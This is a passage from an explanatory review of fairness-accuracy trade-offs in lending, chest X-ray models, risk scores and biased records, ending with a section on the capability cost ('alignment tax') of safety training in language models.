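In the newer work, fairness rules often reduce accuracy by a point or two and sometimes not at all, but a poor method or an unfavourable dataset can make the loss much larger, so "negligible" is too strong a claim. The public programmes remain the best evidence for a very small loss, because Rodolfa and colleagues tested real lists on data from later periods.

### Lending, where the law limits the remedy

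A bank in the United States can't copy the Kansas remedy, because setting separate cut-offs for black and white applicants explicitly takes race into account, which is disparate treatment under the law. The bank has to look for a single model, with the same cut-off for everyone, that leaves a smaller gap.

Barring a method from using group membership when it makes decisions can itself reduce accuracy. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) compares fair methods that may use group membership with ones that may not. It found a performance gap between the two on both datasets tested. The gap was larger on COMPAS, which the paper suggests is because that dataset is small. A method without access to group membership must estimate it from other features, and those estimates are poor when there is little data.

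A second legal idea, disparate impact, gives banks a reason to search for less discriminatory models. Laufer and colleagues describe three steps in a disparate impact case. First, a rejected applicant shows, for example, that the lender's model approves fewer women. The lender then answers that the model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay. The applicant can still win by producing a less discriminatory alternative, a model that meets the same need with a smaller gap in approvals.

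In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) developed a way to check whether such a model exists. The user sets limits on two kinds of error, approving people who will default and rejecting people who would repay. The method searches for the model with the smallest gap within those limits. For linear models, which add up weighted features, it either returns a better model or shows that none exists for the available data. They applied it to real consumer finance data and concluded that lenders' models may discriminate unnecessarily. Where that happens, a fairer model would not have increased the errors the lender cared about.

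Comparing models only on the data at hand can be misleading. Laufer and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that approves every past applicant known to have repaid and every new applicant. The rule makes no mistakes on the old data and leaves no gap in approvals on the new data, but no bank could use it. They conclude that a court can't identify a real alternative from measured performance alone. The court has to judge how the alternative would do on future applicants, and one reasonable sign is whether it is much more complicated than the model it would replace.

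Lenders also lack the data to measure properly how fairness rules affect accuracy. They learn about repayment only from people they lent to, and even that can take years. If a fairer model would approve 1,000 people whom the current model rejects, the lender has no repayment records for them, so any estimate of the accuracy lost or gained rests partly on assumptions about whether they would repay.

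American regulators never settled how large a loss a lender must accept to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), the housing department rejected a requirement that alternatives be "equally effective", and the federal housing finance regulator thought that companies might sometimes have to bear minimal costs. Guidance on credit varied between "equally effective" and "approximately equally effective". In cases against the financing arms of Honda and Toyota over the interest that car dealers added to loans, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed alternatives that would all have reduced the lenders' revenue.

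Companies have used rules of thumb instead. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists several recurring ones. A lender may consider an alternative if its performance is within one to two percentage points of the current model's, or if the difference is within the margin of error. Some lenders also accept a less accurate model as long as it beats an earlier version of their own system. The last rule makes some sense, since the company was once willing to lend using that earlier version. But even one percentage point of accuracy amounts to 1,000 decisions across 100,000 applications.

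*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), which draws on 35 interviews with people who work in and around fair lending, found that financial institutions have a minimum set of practices against discrimination that other fields largely lack. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses mortgage lending to argue that the search for less discriminatory algorithms should compare different types of model as well as different versions of one type.

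The federal duty behind these searches became much weaker in 2026. On April 21, the CFPB posted a final rule ending its use of disparate impact to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, 2026). The rule took effect on July 21. The CFPB says the changes clarify what the statute requires (*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

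Lenders still have reason to look for fairer models. *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, a legal note on Mondaq, advises creditors not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, because liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. A mortgage lender therefore faces more potential liability than a company that offers only car loans.

The rule also faces challenges in court. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes a suit in the District of Columbia that seeks to overturn it. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another suit in Massachusetts on October 29. The center represents the plaintiffs in that suit and announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The announcement cites an estimate that lenders would take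 in $2 billion more a year if they served Black customers at the same rates as white ones. The estimate is of revenue, so it doesn't establish that the extra lending would be profitable.

### Chest X-rays, and what happens at a new hospital

A medical imaging model can flag any number of patients, depending on its cut-off. Missing a disease delays treatment, while a false alarm leads to unnecessary tests. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used chest X-rays from Boston to train 3,456 models to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or the absence of any disease.

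The researchers measured fairness by the error most likely to harm a patient. For the three diseases, this was the share of sick patients the model missed, and for the "no disease" task, the share of sick patients it declared healthy. In ordinary models, these rates differed by as much as 30 percentage points between age groups. For enlarged hearts, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was about 20 points.

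Part of the problem was that the models picked up patients' age, sex and race from the images and seemed to use them as shortcuts. Models whose internal features contained more of this information tended to have larger gaps. The researchers tried several training methods to counter this. Some give more weight to groups on which the model does badly, and others penalise the model for features that reveal a patient's group. The best methods closed the gap for enlarged hearts at a similar AUC, and accepting a slightly lower AUC often made the models much fairer.

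The loss in accuracy again looks negligible when measured by AUC, which captures only whether a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, but other measures got worse. In the "no disease" task, fairer models had lower average precision and a lower F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision and F1 also fell in the task of detecting fluid around the lungs.

In the "no disease" task, the fairer models, meaning those with smaller gaps in error rates, also tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the actual rates, so that about 20% of patients given a 20% risk are sick. When calibration differs between groups, the same score can indicate different risks for patients from different groups, and a doctor could be misled about some of them. The Broward data show the same conflict. Among defendants who scored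 seven on the COMPAS scale, 60% of white and 61% of black defendants were arrested again, so the score indicated about the same risk for both groups, even though the error rates were far apart. Except in special cases, no score can have both equal calibration and equal error rates when the groups differ in their overall rate of disease or crime.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from other institutions, in California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. A model that ranked patients well in Boston usually did so elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. In five of 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak.

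This happened with a model trained in California. On California images, it wrongly declared patients healthy at almost the same rate for women and men. When the unchanged model was used on the Boston images, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, opening a gap of 3.2 points.

A hospital can thus accept lower precision and worse calibration to make a model fairer, then lose the fairness when it shares the model with another hospital. Across 42 tests at other sites, the researchers got smaller fairness gaps on average by choosing models whose internal features revealed the least about a patient's group than by choosing models with the smallest gap at the original hospital. They considered only models whose AUC was close to the best, so this choice did not greatly reduce overall performance. They also noted that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require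 tests at outside hospitals, and argued that regulators should monitor fairness after a model goes into use.

### When equality makes people worse off

A system can satisfy a fairness rule that limits the gap between groups by improving results for the worse-served group or by worsening them for the better-served one. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object that many fairness methods worsen results for the better-served group, or even for every group, which they call "levelling down". They attribute this to how researchers measure fairness, because a method that measures only the gap between groups can't correct anything else.

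Suppose a cancer screening model detects 90% of cancers in group A and 80% in group B. A developer could close the gap by making the model miss more cancers in group A, until it detects 80% in both. For every 100 people with cancer in group A, ten more would go undiagnosed, and nobody in group B would benefit. The developer could instead lower the cut-off for group B until the model detects 90% there too, though this would cause more false alarms. Both versions close the gap, so the first might well look better in a paper that reported only the gap and the overall accuracy.

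The objection has less force when a programme has a fixed number of places. In the invented Kansas case, the list with the fairness rule included 35 fewer white people in need but 25 more non-white people in need. The rule therefore did more than equalise the groups, though one can dispute whether that exchange justified including ten fewer people in need overall.

The trade-off is harder to defend in Broward County. With 30% of defendants detained overall, statistical parity lowers the detention rate for black defendants from 40% to 30% and raises it for white defendants from 18% to 30%. This means jailing low-risk white defendants to equalize the rates. The county could instead detain 18% of both groups, which would jail nobody new but would release more high-risk people and lead to more crime. The study does not estimate the effects of this option because it holds the number of detainees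 fixed.

The chest X-ray results are a partial reply. Yang and colleagues judged each model by its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients, for the group it served worst. They still found models that equalized error rates with little loss in that AUC. However, they accept that such rules often lower overall performance and can leave every group with a less useful model. They recommend plotting the best performance available at each level of fairness and letting the hospital choose.

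Someone who values equality in itself could defend levelling down more directly. A public service that works well only for some citizens may do harm by treating the rest as less important. A developer who may not sell a model until it works equally well for everyone also has a strong incentive to improve it for the worst-served group, but this argument depends on whether improvement is possible, and patients in the better-served group are worse off in the meantime. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that researchers in the field don't do the measurement and analysis needed to justify levelling down, but they don't claim that it could never be justified.

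They propose judging fairness by the harm done to people rather than by the gap between groups alone. A rule in that spirit could set a minimum standard, such as detecting at least 88% of cancers in every group. The screening model above would then have to improve for group B, and it could not pass by missing more cancers in group A. That improvement would still mean more false alarms or paying to collect more images from group B.

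## What if the score does not measure what the system is for?

Every loss in the last section was in predicting a recorded outcome, such as an arrest, a default or a diagnosis. If those records are a poor guide to what the system should achieve, a constraint can lower the score and still make the system better.

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues reported a fault of this kind in an algorithm that chose American patients for extra care. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, health systems use such tools on more than 200 million people in the United States. The algorithm ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost. Cost was a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that mattered, illness. Sicker patients usually cost more, but Black patients had worse access to care, so health systems had spent less on them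 than on equally ill white patients. As a result, the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected for extra help, and correcting the disparity would have raised their share to 46.5% (*Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*). An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem, because the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups (*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*). The remedy was to change the label the algorithm predicted from spending to health. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the corrected version as much fairer and more accurate, but notes that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

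A hospital that has to keep the wrong label can still gain from a constraint. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict costs, using synthetic records that Obermeyer's team had released to mirror the real ones. One model used 150 facts about each patient, including race, sex, age and past spending, and the other used only the 128 about current health. The researchers counted how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size, the model with fewer facts found more of these patients and enrolled more Black patients. Extra facts normally help a model predict the label it learned from, so if the hospital checked only costs, a ban on using race or past spending would probably seem to make the model worse.

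However, a fairness rule applied to the wrong label can do harm. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2018) used the same released data to fill about 1,000 places. When they chose the patients most likely to have high costs, 758 of those enrolled had high costs and 205 were Black. When they also required the list to miss the same share of high-cost patients in each racial group, it had 747 high-cost patients and only 113 Black patients. Black patients in these data were more likely than white patients to have high costs, so the original list had missed a smaller share of the high-cost Black patients, and equalising the shares meant setting a higher bar for Black patients. Among women aged 25 to 34, the pattern was reversed, and the same rule enrolled more Black patients.

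### The 100 places again, with faulty records

In the 100-places example, giving each group 50 places meant reaching three fewer people in need. That figure depends on the recorded chances being accurate. Suppose people in group B seldom see a doctor, so the records miss much of their need, and the 70 people with a recorded chance of 0.5 really have a chance of 0.85.

| | Best choice by the records | 50 places for each group | Best choice by real need |
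|---|---|---|---|
| Places for A and B | 60 and 40 | 50 and 50 | 30 and 70 |
| Expected number in need, by the records | 77 | 74 | 59 |
| Expected number in need, in reality | 80.5 | 81 | 83.5 |

The equal-places rule now reaches slightly more people in need, although the records still show a loss of three. The best choice looks much worse on the records than the other two.

The rule produces a real gain only if under-recording is severe. It moves ten places, each from someone with a 0.8 chance of being in need to someone in group B's lower band. If the true chance in that band is p, the rule changes the expected number of people in need who receive a place by 10 × (p − 0.8), which is a gain only when p is above 0.8. At p = 0.65, need in group B is under-recorded, but the rule still lowers the expected number by 1.5, half the loss calculated from the records.

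### When a fairness rule can correct for biased records

The equal-places rule helped in that example because of the numbers chosen. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove more generally that, under certain conditions, a model that learns from biased records but has to satisfy a particular fairness rule will be the most accurate possible on the true data.

The rule is equal opportunity, which here means accepting the same share of the qualified people in each group. It is the same rule as equal recall in the Kansas programme. Suppose 360 people from group A and 180 from group B have applied to an employer, which learns from its records of past applicants. Half of each group looks promising on paper. Two thirds of the promising applicants would do well in the job, as would one third of the rest. The best policy is to accept the promising ones. But suppose that two thirds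 of the people in group B who would do well are missing from the records. These proportions come from one of Blum and Stangl's illustrations, and the headcounts are invented.

Of the 90 promising applicants in group B, 60 would do well and 30 would not. The records contain only 20 of the 60, so recorded failures outnumber recorded successes 30 to 20. A model that only minimises recorded errors will therefore reject everyone in group B.

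| | Errors by the records | Errors in reality |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule: accept promising applicants from A, nobody from B | 150 | 210 |
| Equal opportunity: accept promising applicants from both groups | 160 | 180 |

By the records, the fairness rule adds ten errors. In reality it removes 30.

The proof has two main steps. The first shows that the best policy passes the fairness test even on the biased records. Because group B's successes go missing at random, the best policy still accepts two thirds of those that remain (20 of 30), the same share as in group A (120 of 180). The second step shows that no other policy that passes the test has fewer recorded errors. A model that rejects everyone in group B must now also reject everyone in group A, where the records are sound, and that would raise the recorded errors to 210. When the only fault is missing people, rejecting everyone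 is the worse option as long as

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\,\big[(1-\eta)\beta - \eta\big] > 0$$

where r is group B's share of the population, η is the error rate of the best policy, and β is the share of group B's successes that remain in the records. The first term is the recorded benefit of treating group A correctly. The second is the recorded benefit of treating group B correctly, which is negative if enough successes are missing. So group A has to be large enough, and outcomes predictable enough, for the first term to outweigh the second. Here the left side is 5/27, and the condition holds.

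A longer version of the condition covers records that also label some of group B's successes as failures. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best policy is wrong less than a third of the time, the result holds as long as at least some of group B's successes are recorded correctly.

The other conditions are demanding. The best policy must accept the same share of each group and make errors at the same rate in both, and those errors must be evenly spread. Blum and Stangl accept that equal rates of success are unrealistic in some settings, but they point to crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. The bias must also affect group B's successes at random. If managers were harsher on promising applicants than on the rest, the first step of the proof would fail. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased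 Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and model, provided that the most accurate model is fair and robust.

The choice of rule matters too. Statistical parity would rule out the best policy in the example, because that policy accepts 50% of group A but only 42% of the people recorded in group B. A stricter rule that also equalises false alarms works when people are missing from the records but not when they are mislabelled. Giving more weight to group B's recorded successes can fix either fault when it occurs alone, but can fail when both are present.

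In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan ran controlled experiments in which they varied the amount and type of bias. They found that once they accounted for the bias, fairness often improved accuracy. They also criticise researchers who cite biased labels as a reason to build fair models and then judge those models against the same labels. In the 2019 NeurIPS reviews of the paper, one reviewer objected that all the experiments used synthetic data. That is a limitation, but synthetic data also let the researchers know the true outcomes, which real records rarely do.

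Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, prove that when requiring equal opportunity lowers accuracy on the available data, there is always some "ideal" version of the data on which the same fair model is also the most accurate. They assume that the recorded outcomes are right and that the bias lies in the features, such as exam scores.

In their example, qualified people in both groups average 4 on an exam. Unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the other. Scores in each of these four sets of people have a standard deviation of 1. If half of each group is qualified, the most accurate pass marks are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other. At those marks, 2.3% of qualified people in the privileged group fail, compared with 6.7% in the other. Lowering the second mark to 2 equalises those rates but reduces accuracy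 in that group from 93.3% to 90.9%. If unqualified people in that group had also averaged 0, a pass mark of 2 would have been the most accurate for both groups, and there would be no trade-off.

Such ideal data can be constructed in every case, so their existence is not evidence that the real data are biased. Here the ideal data imply that the exam overrated unqualified people in the disadvantaged group, which is not the usual complaint about exams. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal data are not unique. They suggest choosing the version closest to the real data, but that version isn't necessarily the true one.

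### Missed cases and false alarms

Even with perfect records, scoring a model by plain accuracy involves a moral choice, because it counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose 1,000 people attend a cancer screening and 50 of them have cancer. One model misses 20 cancers and raises 30 false alarms, so its accuracy is 95%. Another misses 5 and raises 95 false alarms, so its accuracy is 90%. If the hospital decides on ethical grounds that screening may miss no more than a tenth of cancers, it has to use the second model, and accuracy falls from 95% to 90%.

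The second model finds 15 more cancers but raises 65 more false alarms. It is the better model if missing a cancer is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and most doctors and patients would surely say it is.

If a missed case is w times as bad as a false alarm, a model should flag anyone whose risk is above 1/(1+w). Plain accuracy counts both errors equally, so w is 1 and the cut-off is 50%. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* uses a cut-off of 1.5% in a diabetes screening example. By this formula, that treats a missed case as about 66 times as bad as an unnecessary test.

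Richard Rudner made the underlying argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. The risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is called "inductive risk". Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended the argument to earlier decisions in research, such as how to classify ambiguous tissue samples. On this view, a developer who chooses plain accuracy as the score has made a value judgement, whether or not anyone discussed it.

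Even after a hospital has chosen a weight for each kind of error, an ethical constraint can reduce the weighted score. When a programme has a fixed number of places, the weights don't affect which list of people is best, because each extra person missed means one extra person selected by mistake.

### What research on trade-offs takes for granted

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, argue that researchers in this field state their mathematical assumptions carefully but don't examine their moral ones. One such assumption is that accuracy can be measured without regard to history. But if past discrimination has corrupted the labels, a prediction that contradicts its label may be correct. A measured trade-off between fairness and accuracy is then partly a trade-off between fairness and past unfairness, which Cooper and Abrams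 call tautological.

The strength of the tautology charge depends on the label. In their example, American lenders turned down qualified Black applicants, and the data mark those applicants as likely defaulters. This would badly distort a model trained on past lending decisions. The charge is much weaker for a model trained on actual repayment data, which are incomplete but close to what the lender wants to know.

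Cooper and Abrams also object to the phrase "cost of fairness". They say the same curve could equally show a cost of accuracy, and the usual wording means that only fairness has to be justified. They question the common advice to collect more data on disadvantaged groups, since the authorities already watch many of these groups more closely than others. Dutta and colleagues anticipate that objection and reply that people who apply for a job or seek treatment often want the chance to provide more information, and that an institution can collect it from everyone.

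Cooper and Abrams recommend that researchers state their moral assumptions and check whether the conclusions survive when those assumptions change. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, offer a more specific set of checks, borrowed from the social sciences. They start from the point that things like need or social class cannot be observed directly. Any measure of them rests on assumptions, which researchers should state and test before they use the results. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises several of the tests:

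- Content validity: does the measure capture all the relevant aspects of the thing?
- Convergent validity: does it agree with other measures of the same thing?
- Predictive validity: does it predict observable facts that are related to the thing?
- Hypothesis validity: does it support what researchers already know about the thing?

Cost fails the first test as a measure of medical need, because an untreated illness costs nothing. The result of the second test is less clear. Cost and illness tend to rise together across all patients, so a simple correlation might hide the problem. When patients with the same predicted chance of high costs were compared by race, Black patients were considerably more likely to have five or more active chronic conditions.

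*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have correctly passed a conventional validity test as a measure of how much care patients use. To catch the error of using cost to measure need, a hospital must first state that it wants to measure need, then check the measure separately for each group.

### Repairing the records or imposing a rule

A sceptic can answer that the true outcome often can't be observed. In an early version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) say that biased crime data have no easy remedy, because arrests and convictions are usually all that anyone observes. Anyone who dislikes a measured loss can also explain it away by assuming the data are biased. In the 100-places example, assuming a true chance of 0.85 in group B's lower band turned a loss of three people into a gain of half a person.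 A critic could just as easily suppose that the records overstate need in that band. If the true chance were 0.2, which fits the same records, the rule would reach six fewer people in need.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied this problem in arrest data. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. Offences there are more likely to lead to arrest, so this person has probably committed fewer crimes, yet is more likely to be arrested again. Telling a model where people live could therefore improve its predictions of arrest but worsen its predictions of crime. The researchers tested this on 25,918 felony cases from a large American county, but had to simulate who went on to commit crimes. Leaving out location improved predictions of crime if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same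 age and record, and worsened them if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The researchers could not tell from the arrest data alone which assumption was right.

Other evidence can sometimes show whether police records reflect what people did. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that used mobile phone movements to estimate who was speeding, and found that police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods even after accounting for speeding. For violent crime, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* cites evidence that the racial mix of people arrested is in line with what victims report. The Broward County estimates rest on arrests for violent crime, so they are harder to dismiss than estimates based on drug arrests would be. If those arrests do overstate the risk posed by black defendants, fairness rules would raise crime by less than the Broward County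 estimates suggest.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* concludes that developers should repair the label, estimate each person's risk as well as they can, and then choose a policy by weighing its consequences, without requiring equal rates between groups. This approach still allows policymakers to treat groups differently. They might decide, for example, that detaining a single parent does more harm than detaining someone without children, and so require a higher risk before detaining a single parent. The 100-places example supports repairing the label. The programme reaches 83.5 people in need when it uses the true chances, compared with 81 when it uses the faulty records and the equal-places rule.

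Replacing cost with illness may not be enough to fix the score. If the programme exists to improve people's health, it should choose the patients it can help most, who are not necessarily the sickest. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues estimated this benefit with a simple model and found that it had almost no correlation (0.05) with a patient's number of chronic conditions. The estimate is rough and comes from the synthetic records, but it suggests that illness is an imperfect proxy for benefit.

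Obermeyer's team could propose a better label because the hospital held diagnoses as well as bills. When the true outcome is expensive to collect, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small sample and checking the model against it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* used 1,024 patients, 3% of its data, to compare predicting costs with predicting chronic conditions.

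When even a sample is unavailable, equal opportunity has one advantage over repair because the employer in Blum and Stangl's setting doesn't need to know how many successes are missing. But the employer must be right that the two groups are equally qualified and that the successes went missing at random. If the groups really differ, the rule can reduce actual accuracy as well as measured accuracy.

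## Does training a language model to be safe make it less capable?

Safety training for a language model targets dangerous requests, unlike a fairness rule, which changes the same decisions that are scored. The worry is that it may also affect everything else the model does, such as algebra, translation and programming. The alignment tax measures these side effects as the benchmark score before safety training minus the score after, so it is negative if the score rises.

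Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax so that only losses count:

$$\text{tax} = \max(0,\ \text{score before} - \text{score after})$$

The difference matters when researchers average over many models. Suppose safety training has no effect, but chance raises half the models' scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point. Plain subtraction then gives an average of zero, but this version gives half a point.

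### How safety training works

*Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small version of the process. Del Pinal and colleagues fine-tune (train further) Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on examples of following instructions to produce a helpful-only model. When a user asks whether morning or night is better for stealing from a convenience store, this model gives advice about traffic and security cameras. A second model criticises this answer using a written list of ethical principles and rewrites it as a refusal. The question and the refusal make one training example. Del Pinal and colleagues use 500 of these examples, plus 500 that teach only helpfulness.

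Developers can train a model on such data in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the good answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or another model grades them, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. All of these methods change weights that the model also uses for other tasks, such as algebra and translation, so it may get worse at them. Filters outside the model don't change its weights, so they cannot cause this kind of loss.

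### The first measurements

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, credit Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of the alignment tax. In 2022, OpenAI used people's ratings of answers to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and found that some of its benchmark scores fell. OpenAI responded by mixing in the kind of training the model had started with, predicting ordinary text. According to *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, this approach can reduce the losses, but it takes more computing power and developers have to find the right mixture.

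Also in 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models with fewer than about ten billion parameters lost capability when trained to be helpful and harmless, while larger ones gained. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an online essay from 2024, quotes their explanation that larger models learn more from each example and forget less of what they already know.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes a later, more systematic study by Lin and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning from human ratings made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, but a small loss remained.

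### Larger losses in reasoning models

Much of the recent evidence concerns reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-Instruct on worked solutions. They then fine-tuned it with five passes through a set of 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers.

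The experiment used two datasets with different kinds of answer. In the first, DirectRefusal, each answer was a short, fixed line of thought followed by a refusal. In the second, a sample from the existing SafeChain dataset, long reasoning came before each answer. The accuracy figures below are averages over three tests: AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (more mathematics).

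| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful questions given a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals lowered accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving the model less accurate than it was before it learned to reason. Training on the same brief line of thought 1,000 times may have taught it to stop reasoning early. The reasoned refusals lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions. Because the two versions reached different levels of safety, the figures don't show which kind of data would lower accuracy less for the same level of safety.

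The 7.1-point loss is also less certain than it looks. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and the model's score fell from 12 correct to 9. The average weights the three tests equally, so those three questions account for nearly half of the loss.

Training on reasoned refusals had different effects on two other reasoning models. It lowered DeepSeek32B's GPQA score by only one point, but lowered LIMO32B's by eight. It also did not make LIMO32B safer, as the model's rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek32B lost little because a model from the same family had written the SafeChain answers, so the text resembled its own writing.

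Xie and colleagues based a remedy on that idea. They used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the table. Before fine-tuning it on safety data, they had it restate the reasoning and answers in that data in its own words. If a restatement ran past 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or commented on the task instead of doing it, they used the original text.

Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests. Fine-tuning on the original DirectRefusal data reduced this to 18.5%, while fine-tuning on the restated version reduced it only to 48.7%. The model also scored higher with restated data from two other datasets, averaging 42.3% instead of 21.1% with R1-ACT and 44.1% instead of 40.7% with STAR-1. Restating those two datasets left safety about the same. Restating DirectRefusal made the model somewhat easier to trick, and its safe responses on one set of disguised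 harmful requests fell from 98.8% to 91.2%.

Some of the lowest scores probably overstate the loss of ability. After training on the original R1-ACT data, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Guessing would score about 10%, so many of the answers were probably unfinished or in a format the grader couldn't read. That would still be a failure for a user, but it should be much easier to fix than lost knowledge.

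Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, which suggests that it could already recognise harmful requests. If so, studies that train models on 1,000 examples for several rounds may damage their capabilities more than is necessary to achieve the same gain in safety.

### Why safety updates overwrite other skills

Training changes a model through small updates to its weights. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trace the capability lost in safety training to the part of these updates that alters how the model handles ordinary tasks. They propose removing that part.

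A toy layer shows how safety training can make a model less capable. The layer takes in two numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. A maths problem reaches it as (2, 0), a coding problem as (3, 0) and a dangerous request as (1, 1). Safety training needs to raise the output for the dangerous request, and the most direct update adds 0.4 to both weights. This raises that output by 0.8, but it also raises the output for the maths problem by 0.8 and for the coding problem by 1.2, although the safety data gave no reason for those changes. Later layers were trained on the old values, so the model may now get the maths and the code wrong.

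Neither the maths problem nor the coding problem uses the second weight. If the update adds 0.4 to only that weight, their outputs don't change, and the output for the dangerous request still rises by 0.4. The change is half as large, so training may need more steps.

In a real model, a layer multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights, W. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the layer's inputs on ordinary tasks, and let Δ be the safety update. After the update, the outputs on those tasks are

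$$(W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K$$

If ΔK = 0, the outputs do not change. Niu and colleagues call the set of updates that satisfy this condition the null space of K. In the toy layer, this null space contains every update that leaves the first weight unchanged.

To find the null space, they run 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and coding through the model and record the inputs to each layer. They then calculate KKᵀ, a smaller matrix with the same null space, and find the directions in which the recorded inputs have almost no strength. These directions become the columns of a matrix Û. At each training step, they replace the safety update G with its projection:

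$$G \;\rightarrow\; G\,\hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}$$

In the toy layer, this turns (0.4, 0.4) into (0, 0.4). Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough step along the projected update never makes the safety objective worse. The method protects ordinary skills only approximately, because real inputs have some strength in nearly every direction and it has to ignore the weakest directions.

The method was tested on two models. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, the success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench test fell from 7.5% to 0.2%, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 63.6%. The largest loss was on AlpacaEval, which compares the model's answers to everyday instructions with another model's. Its win rate there fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, and the score on a mathematics test stayed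 at about 75%. A rival method, W-DOOR, made Qwen about equally safe on HarmBench but halved its score on the mathematics test.

Reinforcement learning usually protects a model's skills by penalizing it for drifting away from the original model. Niu and colleagues found that with this penalty the model kept its skills but lost much of the gain in safety. With neither the penalty nor the projection, it became safe but lost skill.

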